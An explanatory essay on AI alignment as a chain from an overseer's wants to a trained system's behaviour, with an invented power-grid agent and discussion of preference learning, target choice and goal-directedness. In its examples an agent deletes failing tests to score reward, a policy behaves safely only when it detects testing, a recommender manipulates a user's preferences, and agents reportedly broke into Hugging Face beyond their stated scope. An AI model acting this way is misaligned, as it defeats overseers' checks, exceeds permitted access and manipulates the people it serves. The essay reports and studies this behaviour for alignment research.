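# The mapping from what a human overseer wants to what an AI system does

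## From what an overseer wants to what a system does

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what people want. The problem exists because programmers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training instead of writing it line by line. They express what they want in a form a computer can use, then run a process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, which determine the system's behaviour, until the system performs well. Any of these steps can introduce a difference between what people want and what the system does.

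In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene once they have started. He warned that before starting such a machine, its users need to be certain that the purpose they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier.

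Wiener compared the purpose we desire with the purpose we put into the machine. A system trained today has more than these two stages, and it helps to name each one.

### The chain

The overseer is the person or group whose wants the system should serve and who directs its training or use. Five kinds of object lie between the overseer's wants and events in the world.

| Stage | Symbol | What kind of object it is |
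|---|---|---|
| Target | T | What the overseer wants from the system. In the simplest idealisation, a ranking of possible outcomes |
| Specification | S | Something finite that stands in for the target during training: written principles, examples, ratings or a reward function |
| Parameters | θ | A list of numbers, a few million long in a small research network and many billions long in a large one |
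| Policy | π | A function that takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action |
| Outcomes | O | What happens in the world: strictly, a probability for each possible course of events |

Four functions connect them. Specifying (σ) turns the target into a specification, training (A) turns the specification into parameters, running the network (N) turns parameters into a policy, and the world (W) turns the policy into outcomes. The whole mapping is their composition:

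O = W(N(A(σ(T))))

The formula leaves out some inputs. Training also depends on the network's design, its random starting values and the order of the data, and outcomes depend on everything else going on in the world.

People know some of these functions much better than others. Nobody has a formula for σ, which humans carry out with varying care. A and N are computer programs, and an engineer who has kept the code, the data and the random seed can in principle run them again, but that is far from understanding them. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) points out that many different settings of θ can give exactly the same policy, so there is no single correct setting for an inspector to look for.

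Later steps in the chain can sometimes affect earlier ones. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, note that when a system learns by acting, its actions help determine the data it learns from. Outcomes can also change the target. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, imagine a traffic system that satisfies its users by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

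### Training on examples and on reward

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The numbers, its parameters, set how strongly each of many simple units acts on the units in the next layer. They start out random. Training software feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the output that the example calls for, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the match gets worse. It then shifts every parameter slightly:

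θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here L is the loss averaged over a batch of examples, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Repeating this step enough times produces a network that does well on the examples. The rules the network ends up using come from this optimisation, without anyone writing them in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the features the network picks out at each layer arise the same way.

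For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the wanted output is the next word. Developers use next-word prediction as a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want, which is a sensible reply to any prompt. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes this proxy as powerful but far from perfect.

Training on reward suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but someone can score an attempt. The system acts, a reward function assigns a number to the action or its result, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more probable. Programmers can write the reward function by hand or train a second network to supply it. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose which looked more like a backflip. Hundreds of these judgements were enough for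 the robot to learn to do a backflip. Developers can also use a set of written principles to generate the feedback for training, as in Constitutional AI, which *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists among current techniques.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on chosen examples, feedback from human raters and written constitutions all shape the policy indirectly, by changing the data that the network in effect trains on. The data change which parameters score well, and the parameters change the behaviour. An overseer who dislikes one particular action therefore cannot remove it by deleting a line of code.

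Generalisation, which is how the trained system behaves in situations that were not in its training data, is what matters in the end. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two rules lead the agent to different objects. A difference between the situations met in training and those met in use is called distribution shift.

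### An agent on the power grid

Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid has an AI agent maintain the software that forecasts demand, reads sensors on the lines and advises the control room. The agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and work through a task over many steps. It fixes bugs, installs security updates and restarts servers. The overseer is the company's engineering team. The case is invented, but utilities are moving toward this kind of use. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that they already use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance comes first. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

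The team's target is secure software and an uninterrupted supply. In a heatwave these goals conflict, because an urgent security update means restarting a server that the control room needs. If the team has never decided which goal should take priority, a specification has no decision to capture.

The team then writes a specification. The agent earns a point for every fault report it closes with all automatic tests passing, and loses points for each minute of downtime. It can earn the point by repairing the fault or by deleting the failing test. Deleting the test is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy while failing the target. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case. Designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They add that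 a weaker algorithm might never find such a trick, so a small error in S can be harmless for years and start to matter when A improves.

Training takes place on simulated copies of the company's systems, where demand is always low at night. The rules "restart servers when load is low" and "restart servers at night" therefore fit the data equally well, as with the red doors. Training happens to produce a network that follows the second rule. On the coldest night of January, when electric heaters are running across the region, that network will restart a server at peak load.

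To run the agent on its own modest hardware, the company next compresses the network's parameters, storing each number less precisely and dropping some altogether. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compression tends to trade some performance for simplicity. If the lost performance includes the agent's caution in rare emergencies, the results of routine checks may well look the same as before.

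A policy can go wrong in a way that testing misses, because its actions depend on the whole situation, including whether it is being tested. The same π can ask permission before every risky command on a test server and skip the request on a live one. By early 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The outcome can still be bad when the agent installs a correct update for good reasons. For example, a substation may drop off the network because an old, undocumented controller relied on the bug that the update fixed. The fault here is in what everyone believed about W. Krakovna and colleagues observe that such false assumptions are usually about details that never occurred to the designer. It may also be hard to work out afterwards what happened. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not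 reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### Names for the gaps

Researchers have named these gaps in two main ways. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini opened the safety research blog of the AI company DeepMind with a post that divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, as Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced. Under specification, the framework distinguishes three levels. Rudner and Toner explain them with a robot that has to move a mug:

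- The **ideal specification** is a complete description of what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, and nothing broken.
- The **design specification** is what the designer actually builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position.
- The **revealed specification** is what the robot turns out to do, or the objective that an observer would infer from watching it.

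In the chain's notation, the ideal specification is T written out in full, the design specification is S, and an observer infers the revealed specification from π and O. Any difference between the ideal and design specifications arises in σ, while any difference between the design and revealed specifications arises somewhere in A, N or W. An observer cannot tell where from the three levels alone.

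Amazon's experimental tool for rating job applicants shows why it is useful to identify which two levels differ. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates. It trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as a case of a bad proxy. That seems right, because the tool did resemble past hiring, as its design specification required, so more training on the same data would not have helped.

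Hubinger and colleagues introduced the other pair of names in 2019. Outer alignment, which concerns σ, means that the objective used in training matches what the programmers intend. A more recent paper, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), defines the whole alignment problem in much the same terms, as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. In one of its examples, the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and there is no gap because a sound proof checker rewards exactly what the user wants.

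Inner alignment concerns A. As Hubinger and colleagues use the term, it applies to a network that searches through possible plans and scores them by an objective stored inside it, and it means that this internal objective matches the training objective. Many networks may contain no such search. In a looser sense, inner alignment means that the trained system pursues the training objective, whatever mechanism produces its behaviour. This looser sense is more useful for the chain as a whole.

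Deleting failing tests is an outer failure, because the grid company's reward function permits it. Restarting a server at peak load because it is night is an inner failure in the looser sense, provided the reward function would have penalized it. The disagreement over the heatwave fits neither term, because the team has no settled intention for an objective to match. The forgotten controller also fits neither term. The distinction between outer and inner failures, which has its critics, covers the middle of the chain but not either end.

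### The forward and the inverse problem

There are two things an engineer might want to do with a mapping like this. The forward problem is to predict behaviour from a given specification and training procedure, including behaviour in situations that the training data do not cover. The inverse problem starts from a wanted policy π* and asks for a specification and a training procedure that produce it, so that N(A(S)) comes close to π*. It may have many solutions or none. (Some authors also speak of "forward" and "backward" alignment, but they mean something else: training systems to be aligned, and then evaluating and governing them, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* explains.)

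Running the training does not solve the forward problem. It produces the policy as a file of numbers, and the grid company can test that policy only in the situations its engineers think of.

Wang and Murfet have tackled both problems together on a small scale. Let h describe the mix of training data, and let μ be a set of measurements of the trained network's internal structure. For very small changes they write

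dμ = χ dh

where χ is a matrix that records how far each measurement moves when the data shift towards each kind of example. This is a forward model. To invert it they compute

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. Given a wanted change in the network's structure, the equation yields the smallest change in the data that should bring it about. Some changes lie out of reach, because no available reweighting of the data pushes the network in that direction.

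Wang and Murfet trained small networks to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. The training data fit two rules equally well: accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept only strings that nest properly. The data left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", and these served as the test. Across 100 networks trained on the original data, mean accuracy on the test strings was 0.310, so most networks had learned to count. Wang and Murfet then used their measurements to choose extra training strings. One set lowered mean accuracy to 0.004, with all 100 networks counting, and another raised it to 0.497.

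This is real control over generalisation, and it came from examples that both rules classify identically. But the control was uneven, since the intervention in favour of nesting still left the average network wrong on about half the test strings. Wang and Murfet chose the strings for that intervention to make the counting rule more complex for a network to implement, but their measurements showed that the strings had mainly made the nesting rule simpler. They suspect that the linear equation breaks down for changes of realistic size. They found the discrepancy because they knew the two rules in advance and could measure both solutions, neither of which would be true for the grid company.

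The episode shows why treating alignment as modelling means solving both the forward and the inverse problem. With only a forward model, an engineer can foresee that a reward function will lead to deleted tests, but has to find a better reward function by guesswork. A recipe for the inverse problem supplies a specification that has worked before, but the engineer needs the forward model to check it and tell where it will stop working.

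Current practice has neither in any strong form. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare it to industrial chemistry with a piece missing, because developers control the ingredients and can predict a network's average test loss quite well but do not know in advance what abilities and properties the network will have. They consider the objection that trial and error is enough, given that machine learning reached its present abilities with hardly any theory of this kind. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, and that engineers came to need thermodynamics once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures and people died. A more direct reason for doubt is that trial and error works only if the errors appear during the trials, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice.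 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding that safety requires may turn out to be intractable.

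## What the overseer wants

The chain begins with the target, T, which is what the overseer wants. This could mean the words of a request, the purpose behind them, or what would actually be best for the person making it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The differences between them become clear when an agent has to act.

### Six readings of one request

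In this example, the grid company's agent can now switch lines and disconnect customers as well as maintain software. On a hot evening, an engineer at the company tells it, "Stop the overload alarms on line 7 tonight." Line 7 has a cracked joint, which an inspector described in a report the engineer has not read.

| Target | The agent does | What happens to line 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It switches off the alarms. The line stays overloaded. |
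| Intentions | What I mean it to do | It draws on reserve batteries until the load is back within the limit. |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | It moves the excess to line 8, which then runs too hot. The engineers have always done this, because batteries cost money and line 8 has no alarm. |
| Ideal preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | It runs the line at half load until midnight, then takes it out of service. Had the engineer read the report, she would have accepted a small risk of fire to avoid a blackout on her shift. |
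| Interests | What is objectively best for me | It takes the line out at once, since a fire could ruin the company, and cuts off a residential district where compensation is cheap. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | It takes the line out at once but cuts off a factory instead, at greater cost, because some people in the district depend on medical equipment at home. |

Gabriel objects to stopping at any of the first five. Hardly anyone wants an agent as literal as the one in the first row, which would grant King Midas's wish exactly as he stated it and turn everything he touched to gold. Much research therefore aims at intentions, and Gabriel agrees that it should. But people can form an intention without important information, as the engineer does, or intend to hurt someone. A system that works faster than people will also face decisions that nobody has formed an intention about.

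The advantage of using revealed preferences is that the data already exist. But people seldom face emergencies, so their past choices are poor evidence of how they would want one handled. The grid company has years of data on ordinary hot evenings but none on a hot evening with a cracked joint. People also choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had little all their lives may come to want little, so a system that served their preferences would help to keep them poor.

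Ideal preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but David Hume argued that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim. Ideal preferences could therefore still include the engineer's wish to keep the blackout from happening during her shift. Interests are a better target in this respect, and people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about morality in general. Yet stealing can be in someone's interest. The remaining target is values, and Gabriel favours principles that combine the other targets, though someone has to choose those principles. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else.

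Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers could solve the technical steps first and load in whichever target people later agreed on. Training on reward adds up a score over time, which suits moral theories that also add up a good, such as utilitarianism. But rights don't work this way. If people on ventilators have a right to power, no saving in compensation outweighs it, whereas a reward function that subtracts a large number for cutting them off will still give a higher score for doing so once the saving is large enough. The available training methods may therefore limit which targets engineers can give a system.

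An overseer may not even be able to rank all outcomes. *The Specification Trap* (T. Spizzirri, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so some pairs of outcomes have no correct order. Software can represent this by keeping every option that no other option beats on all counts. The agent still has to pick one of them, which reintroduces a weighting of the values. It could ask a person each time. Spizzirri thinks this would not work at scale, but it might work for a few decisions a night in one control room.

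### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose the company settles on preferences and hopes to learn them by watching its engineers. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning: instead of training a policy from a reward function, they infer a reward function from somebody's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this inference has two unknowns and only one equation:

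π = p(R)

Here π is the person's policy and R is the reward function that describes what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call p the planner, meaning everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

Take an engineer who restarts a server when load is low and waits when load is high. At least three pairs fit.

| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | Low load | High load |
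|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for restarting at low load or waiting at high load, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest score | Restart | Wait |
| −1 for restarting at low load or waiting at high load, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score | Restart | Wait |
| 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the scores | Restart | Wait |

The engineer in the second row intends sabotage but always chooses the wrong action for it. Watching her for longer cannot show whether this description is right, because reversing both her preferences and her planner leaves her action in every situation unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the more general result that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy regardless of the reward.

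Their less contrived example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing and has concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair. Calling is sensible under either explanation, even though the two preferences are exact opposites in this hand. We could learn more by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on what she knows.

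Preferring the simpler explanation looks like the obvious way out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which is a standard formal version of Occam's razor. Reversing a sensible pair takes two minus signs, so a person's preferences and their exact opposite come out about equally simple. The do-nothing explanation in the last row does even better. A program that produces any pair (p, R) can also produce the policy, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

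K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c

where c is a small constant. The last row needs only the policy and a zero, which puts it close to that minimum.

A realistic account of a person needs much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Separating the taste for chocolate from the bias requires quantifying the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such figures depend on judgements that vary between cultures, and even within one person from day to day, so they cannot be derived from the policy alone. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not fix this.

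Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. Simplicity depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could express the sensible pair in one character. The claim that realistic accounts are complex is a conjecture with qualitative support. The claim about the minus signs rests on a much weaker assumption, that any ordinary language can express them briefly.

The conclusion also leaves open the possibility of knowing what people want. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Even a modest one, such as "this engineer usually does what she thinks will keep the power on", can let a system learn a great deal from data, but the system cannot use the same data to check the assumption.

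Asking people to rate a system's answers leaves a similar gap. As Spizzirri points out, a rater who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep conviction or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options, but the recorded choice is the same in each case.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

With the right normative assumption, the observer knows exactly how the person turns preferences into actions. Even then, unlimited data leaves some ambiguity about what those preferences are. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data.

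They treat a source of data as a function f, which takes in the true reward function and gives out what the observer sees. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can tell R₁ from R₂. Let g be whatever the engineers want to compute from the reward function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

or in words, when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result.

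One harmless case has been known since 1999. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent collects Φ(s′) on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run everything cancels except the payment at the start, which is the same whatever the agent does. R₁ and R₂ therefore have the same best policies, in this environment and in any other.

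A different kind of ambiguity is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose restarting a server sometimes crashes it, and waiting always scores 0.

| | Clean restart | Crash | Average if 10% crash | Average if 50% crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | +2 | −8 | +1 | −3 |
| R₂ | 0 | +10 | +1 | +5 |

An engineer would restart the old servers, where one restart in ten ends in a crash, whether her reward function penalises crashes (R₁) or rewards them (R₂). Even her mistakes would look the same if, as many models assume, their frequency depends on how much worse the wrong choice is on average. On those servers, the agent can learn either function without it making a difference. If the company then installs servers where half of restarts end in a crash, an agent with R₁ leaves them alone, while an agent with R₂ restarts them.

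Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the data reveal only such averages, the learned reward can give any value to an action whose results have changed. The proof requires a reward function that can depend on what happens after the action, which is the natural way to score a crash. Distribution shift can therefore do damage even if the overseer behaved flawlessly in training and the system learned everything it could from that behaviour.

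Comparisons can carry more information than demonstrations. Suppose people compare pairs of recorded runs, as they did for the simulated backflip, and make more mistakes when two runs are close in value. Their error rate then shows how much better one run is than the other. If the errors follow a known formula, unlimited comparisons of partial runs determine the reward for every step that can occur. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their answers would give only the order of the runs. The order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

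Combining sources helps when they are ambiguous in different ways, and so does watching people in several environments. For example, the company could record its engineers on both kinds of server. All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the human, but real engineers don't follow any formula exactly. A later, fuller treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that eliminating either the ambiguity or the errors in the human model is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

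### Whether there is a target to find

The difficulties described so far assume that there is a target to learn. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) makes the more radical claim that alignment has no well-defined target.

Part of the argument is that values differ between groups and conflict within one person, and that even a small technical correction involves taking sides. For example, removing gender stereotypes from a language system's word associations requires someone to judge which associations are harmful stereotypes. Researchers who tried this cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" and kept the one between "queen" and "female".

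Targets also change, sometimes because the facts change. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds, which is harmless as far as anyone knows at the time. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the overseer might then wish the system had not helped.

Deploying an AI system can itself change what its overseer wants, which Großmann calls performative target shift. Carroll, Foote and colleagues had already modelled this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their toy example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets a higher total by converting him,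 provided it looks at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would have objected, but the converted Bob is satisfied, and the mathematics does not settle which of them the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome, as when a teacher gives a student a taste for something difficult.

Großmann's remaining point is that, because nobody can observe an intention directly, it is easy to say after a disaster that the result was "unintended" and the system therefore misaligned. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, its overseers would have been delighted. But if transformers went on to cause severe harm, a judge who looked only at consequences would have to call that system misaligned all along. Used this way, the word "misaligned" explains every failure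 after the fact without helping anyone predict one.

The arguments from disagreement and change show that there is no single permanent target for everybody, but they don't show that a particular overseer has no definite target on a particular day. The hindsight argument works only against a careless use of the word "unintended", as Großmann's own opening example illustrates. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, one of them wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and that they should continue anyway. The intention was clear enough beforehand for an agent to write it down. The influence argument is harder to answer because it applies even to one person with clear wants.

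### Fixing, narrowing and choosing the target

Großmann recommends addressing the hindsight problem by fixing the target in advance. An overseer can judge an agent by the target as it stood when the agent acted, just as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. If the grid company writes down in May which customers it will disconnect last, it cannot decide in August that the agent should have guessed a different order.

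Carroll and colleagues show that a system that serves only a person's initial preferences can lock them in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away. They compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count when preferences change, among them the current self, the final self and the self that would have developed without the system. Each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many settings. The most cautious of the eight allows an action plan only if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything except inaction.

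Spizzirri thinks the trouble starts when a specification can no longer be revised, but considers a fixed one often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside. This distinction seems sensible. The company can hold the agent to the May list all summer and revise the list in the autumn, as long as the people revising it don't get all their information from the agent.

Another reply is to consider only one overseer and one task. This removes most of the disagreement, and Großmann accepts that people can often specify a target for narrow tasks, for instance by restricting an agent to a list of approved actions. But the overseer can still fail to say what she wants. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest leaves, which are stale. The user wanted good ones but did not think to say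 so. The paper defines a stated goal as misaligned if the robot has some way to achieve it that fails the user's real goal.

They trace the failure to the user's false beliefs about the robot, and use those beliefs to work out what she wants. Suppose the user also gives the robot a plan to fetch the ladder, climb it, and take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard. The robot cannot climb, but it can work out where the plan would have ended if her beliefs about the robot had been correct. Everything she wants must be somewhere in that imagined result. The robot can then ask a few questions to learn that the good leaves matter to her and the ladder does not. The method can recover a goal the user never stated, but it requires knowing what she believes about the robot and assumes that only the final result matters to her.

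Neither reply helps when an agent's actions affect people who never agreed to its target, such as the residents who might lose power. For these cases, Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true morality. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not count on persuading everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on those who remained unpersuaded.

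Gabriel considers several procedures. One is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share. The best candidate is human rights, but the widely accepted rights mostly forbid things and give little guidance on what to do. Published codes of AI ethics also seem to converge. A 2019 survey of 84 codes found five common principles, including transparency and fairness, but the codes differed substantially over what those principles meant. Another procedure is to work out what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want safety and some human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off. Voting is another option, although Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no rule for combining individual rankings meets every reasonable condition.

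*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise relies on principles that come from fair deliberation and that people actively endorse. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, adds that aiming at human intentions, or at being helpful, honest and harmless, does not justify a system to the people it affects. A fair process is meant to justify it to them.

Großmann answers that this only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The move is arguably an improvement, because people who disagree about whether to cut off the factory or the district may still accept a public consultation on the order of disconnection, and the company can show afterwards whether it followed the result.

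A more practical difficulty arises after everyone has agreed. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle particular cases, and cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the data people label to train models. If the consultation puts care homes last in the order of disconnection, the agent still has to decide whether a private house with one patient on a ventilator counts as a care home. According to Razeghi, many such decisions become visible only in what a system does in use, so an auditor who tests the agent on a fixed set of old cases may never see how it decides this one.

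## What it means for a system to have a goal

Anyone with access to the logs can see what a system has done, so its behaviour is easier to observe than the target. But logs are long and only record past behaviour. People therefore tend to summarise a policy by naming a goal, such as "the agent is trying to keep the power on". If the summary is right, it also applies to situations that have never come up. People use the word "goal" in at least three senses, though, and evidence that a system has a goal in one sense may be weak evidence that it has one in another.

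### Three meanings of "goal"

A goal may be a pattern in choices. A system that picks A over B, B over C and A over C makes choices that fit the ranking A, B, C, whatever goes on inside it.

A system's goal may be an **inner objective**, a state inside the system that ranks possible outcomes and that the system uses to choose between plans. Inner alignment in its strict sense concerns goals of this kind.

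Saying that a system has a goal may also be a **predictive description**. According to interpretationism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and acts rationally on them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models and argues that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take more seriously the idea that these models have desires.

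Here is how the three senses apply to three systems.

| | Pattern in choices | Inner objective | Predictive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20°C | Yes. It heats below 20°C and stops above. | No. It stores a temperature but compares no plans. | Of little use. "It wants 20°C" is no shorter than the rule for its switch. |
| Chess program | Yes. Its moves tend to win. | Yes. It scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. | Very useful. "It wants to win" covers positions that nobody has listed. |
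| Language model told to play a ruthless trader | Yes, while the role lasts. | Unknown | Useful while the role lasts |

Predicting the thermostat's behavior by assuming it wants the room at 20°C can even mislead, because a person who wanted that would close an open window and the thermostat will not. Assuming the chess program wants to win works well, though it is a better guide to the result of a game than to the next move. An observer could reliably predict the next move only by playing as well as the program does.

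Language models are an awkward case. Programmers often describe them in terms of beliefs, and doing so often helps. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who realises that Gemini "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, and so knows what to add to the prompt. But the paper also warns that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's or an animal's, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The trader's greed therefore belongs to the model together with its prompt. Training may also select among the characters a model can play. A network that did contain an inner objective might build a new one for each context instead of storing a permanent one.

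### Why a goal has to be short

Without some restriction, the pattern sense is empty. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation, and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

where s is the situation and a the action. Following π earns the highest possible reward at every step, so π is optimal for R. This works for a chess program, a broken thermostat and a stone, which turns out to be a flawless maximiser of lying still. Armstrong and Mindermann fitted any reward function to any policy by adjusting the planner. Here the planner is perfect and the reward function does all the adjusting.

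The trick fails as an explanation because R is only the policy written out again. For a robot in a maze of 10,000 squares with no loops, listing one of four moves for every square takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits, and writing out R takes just as many. If the robot always heads for the exit, an observer who has the map can describe the policy by naming the exit in 14 bits and adding a path-finding program of, say, 2,000 bits. If the robot goes wrong on 100 squares, each exception adds about 16 bits, 14 for the square and 2 for the move. The total is then roughly 3,600 bits, still far below 20,000. If someone moves the exit, the observer needs another 14 bits to predict the robot's new route from every square.

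A goal explains behaviour when the goal, the method of pursuing it and the exceptions together take less space to describe than the behaviour itself. With more than about 1,100 exceptions coded in this way, describing the robot's behaviour in terms of its supposed goal would no longer save space.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the measure depends on how well "it wants the cheese" predicts that behaviour.

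The hypothesis needs a level of skill before it predicts anything, because a clumsy mouse may want cheese too. For each level of skill, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. When there is a single decision, that policy has the form

π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · U(s, a))

where U(s, a) is the average utility of action a in situation s. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it picks the better action more reliably. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

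MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average runs over what the system actually does. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the best fit for the mouse is β = log 2. The average log probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. In bits, the cheese hypothesis saves 0.28 of the single bit that each of the clumsy mouse's decisions would otherwise cost. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a negative β predicts it perfectly.

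MacDermott and colleagues block the trivial reward function by letting the utility depend only on chosen variables, such as where the mouse ends up, that leave out the system's own actions. They mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any system that always responds in the same way gets the top score when measured against its own output, so a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observers don't think to include the variable the system is actually steering.

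One of their experiments shows that inferring goals from behaviour can pick out the wrong goal. They gave an agent in a small grid a target of one to four squares and computed its best policy. As the target grew, the score for the true reward function fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that fitted best. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its behaviour better.

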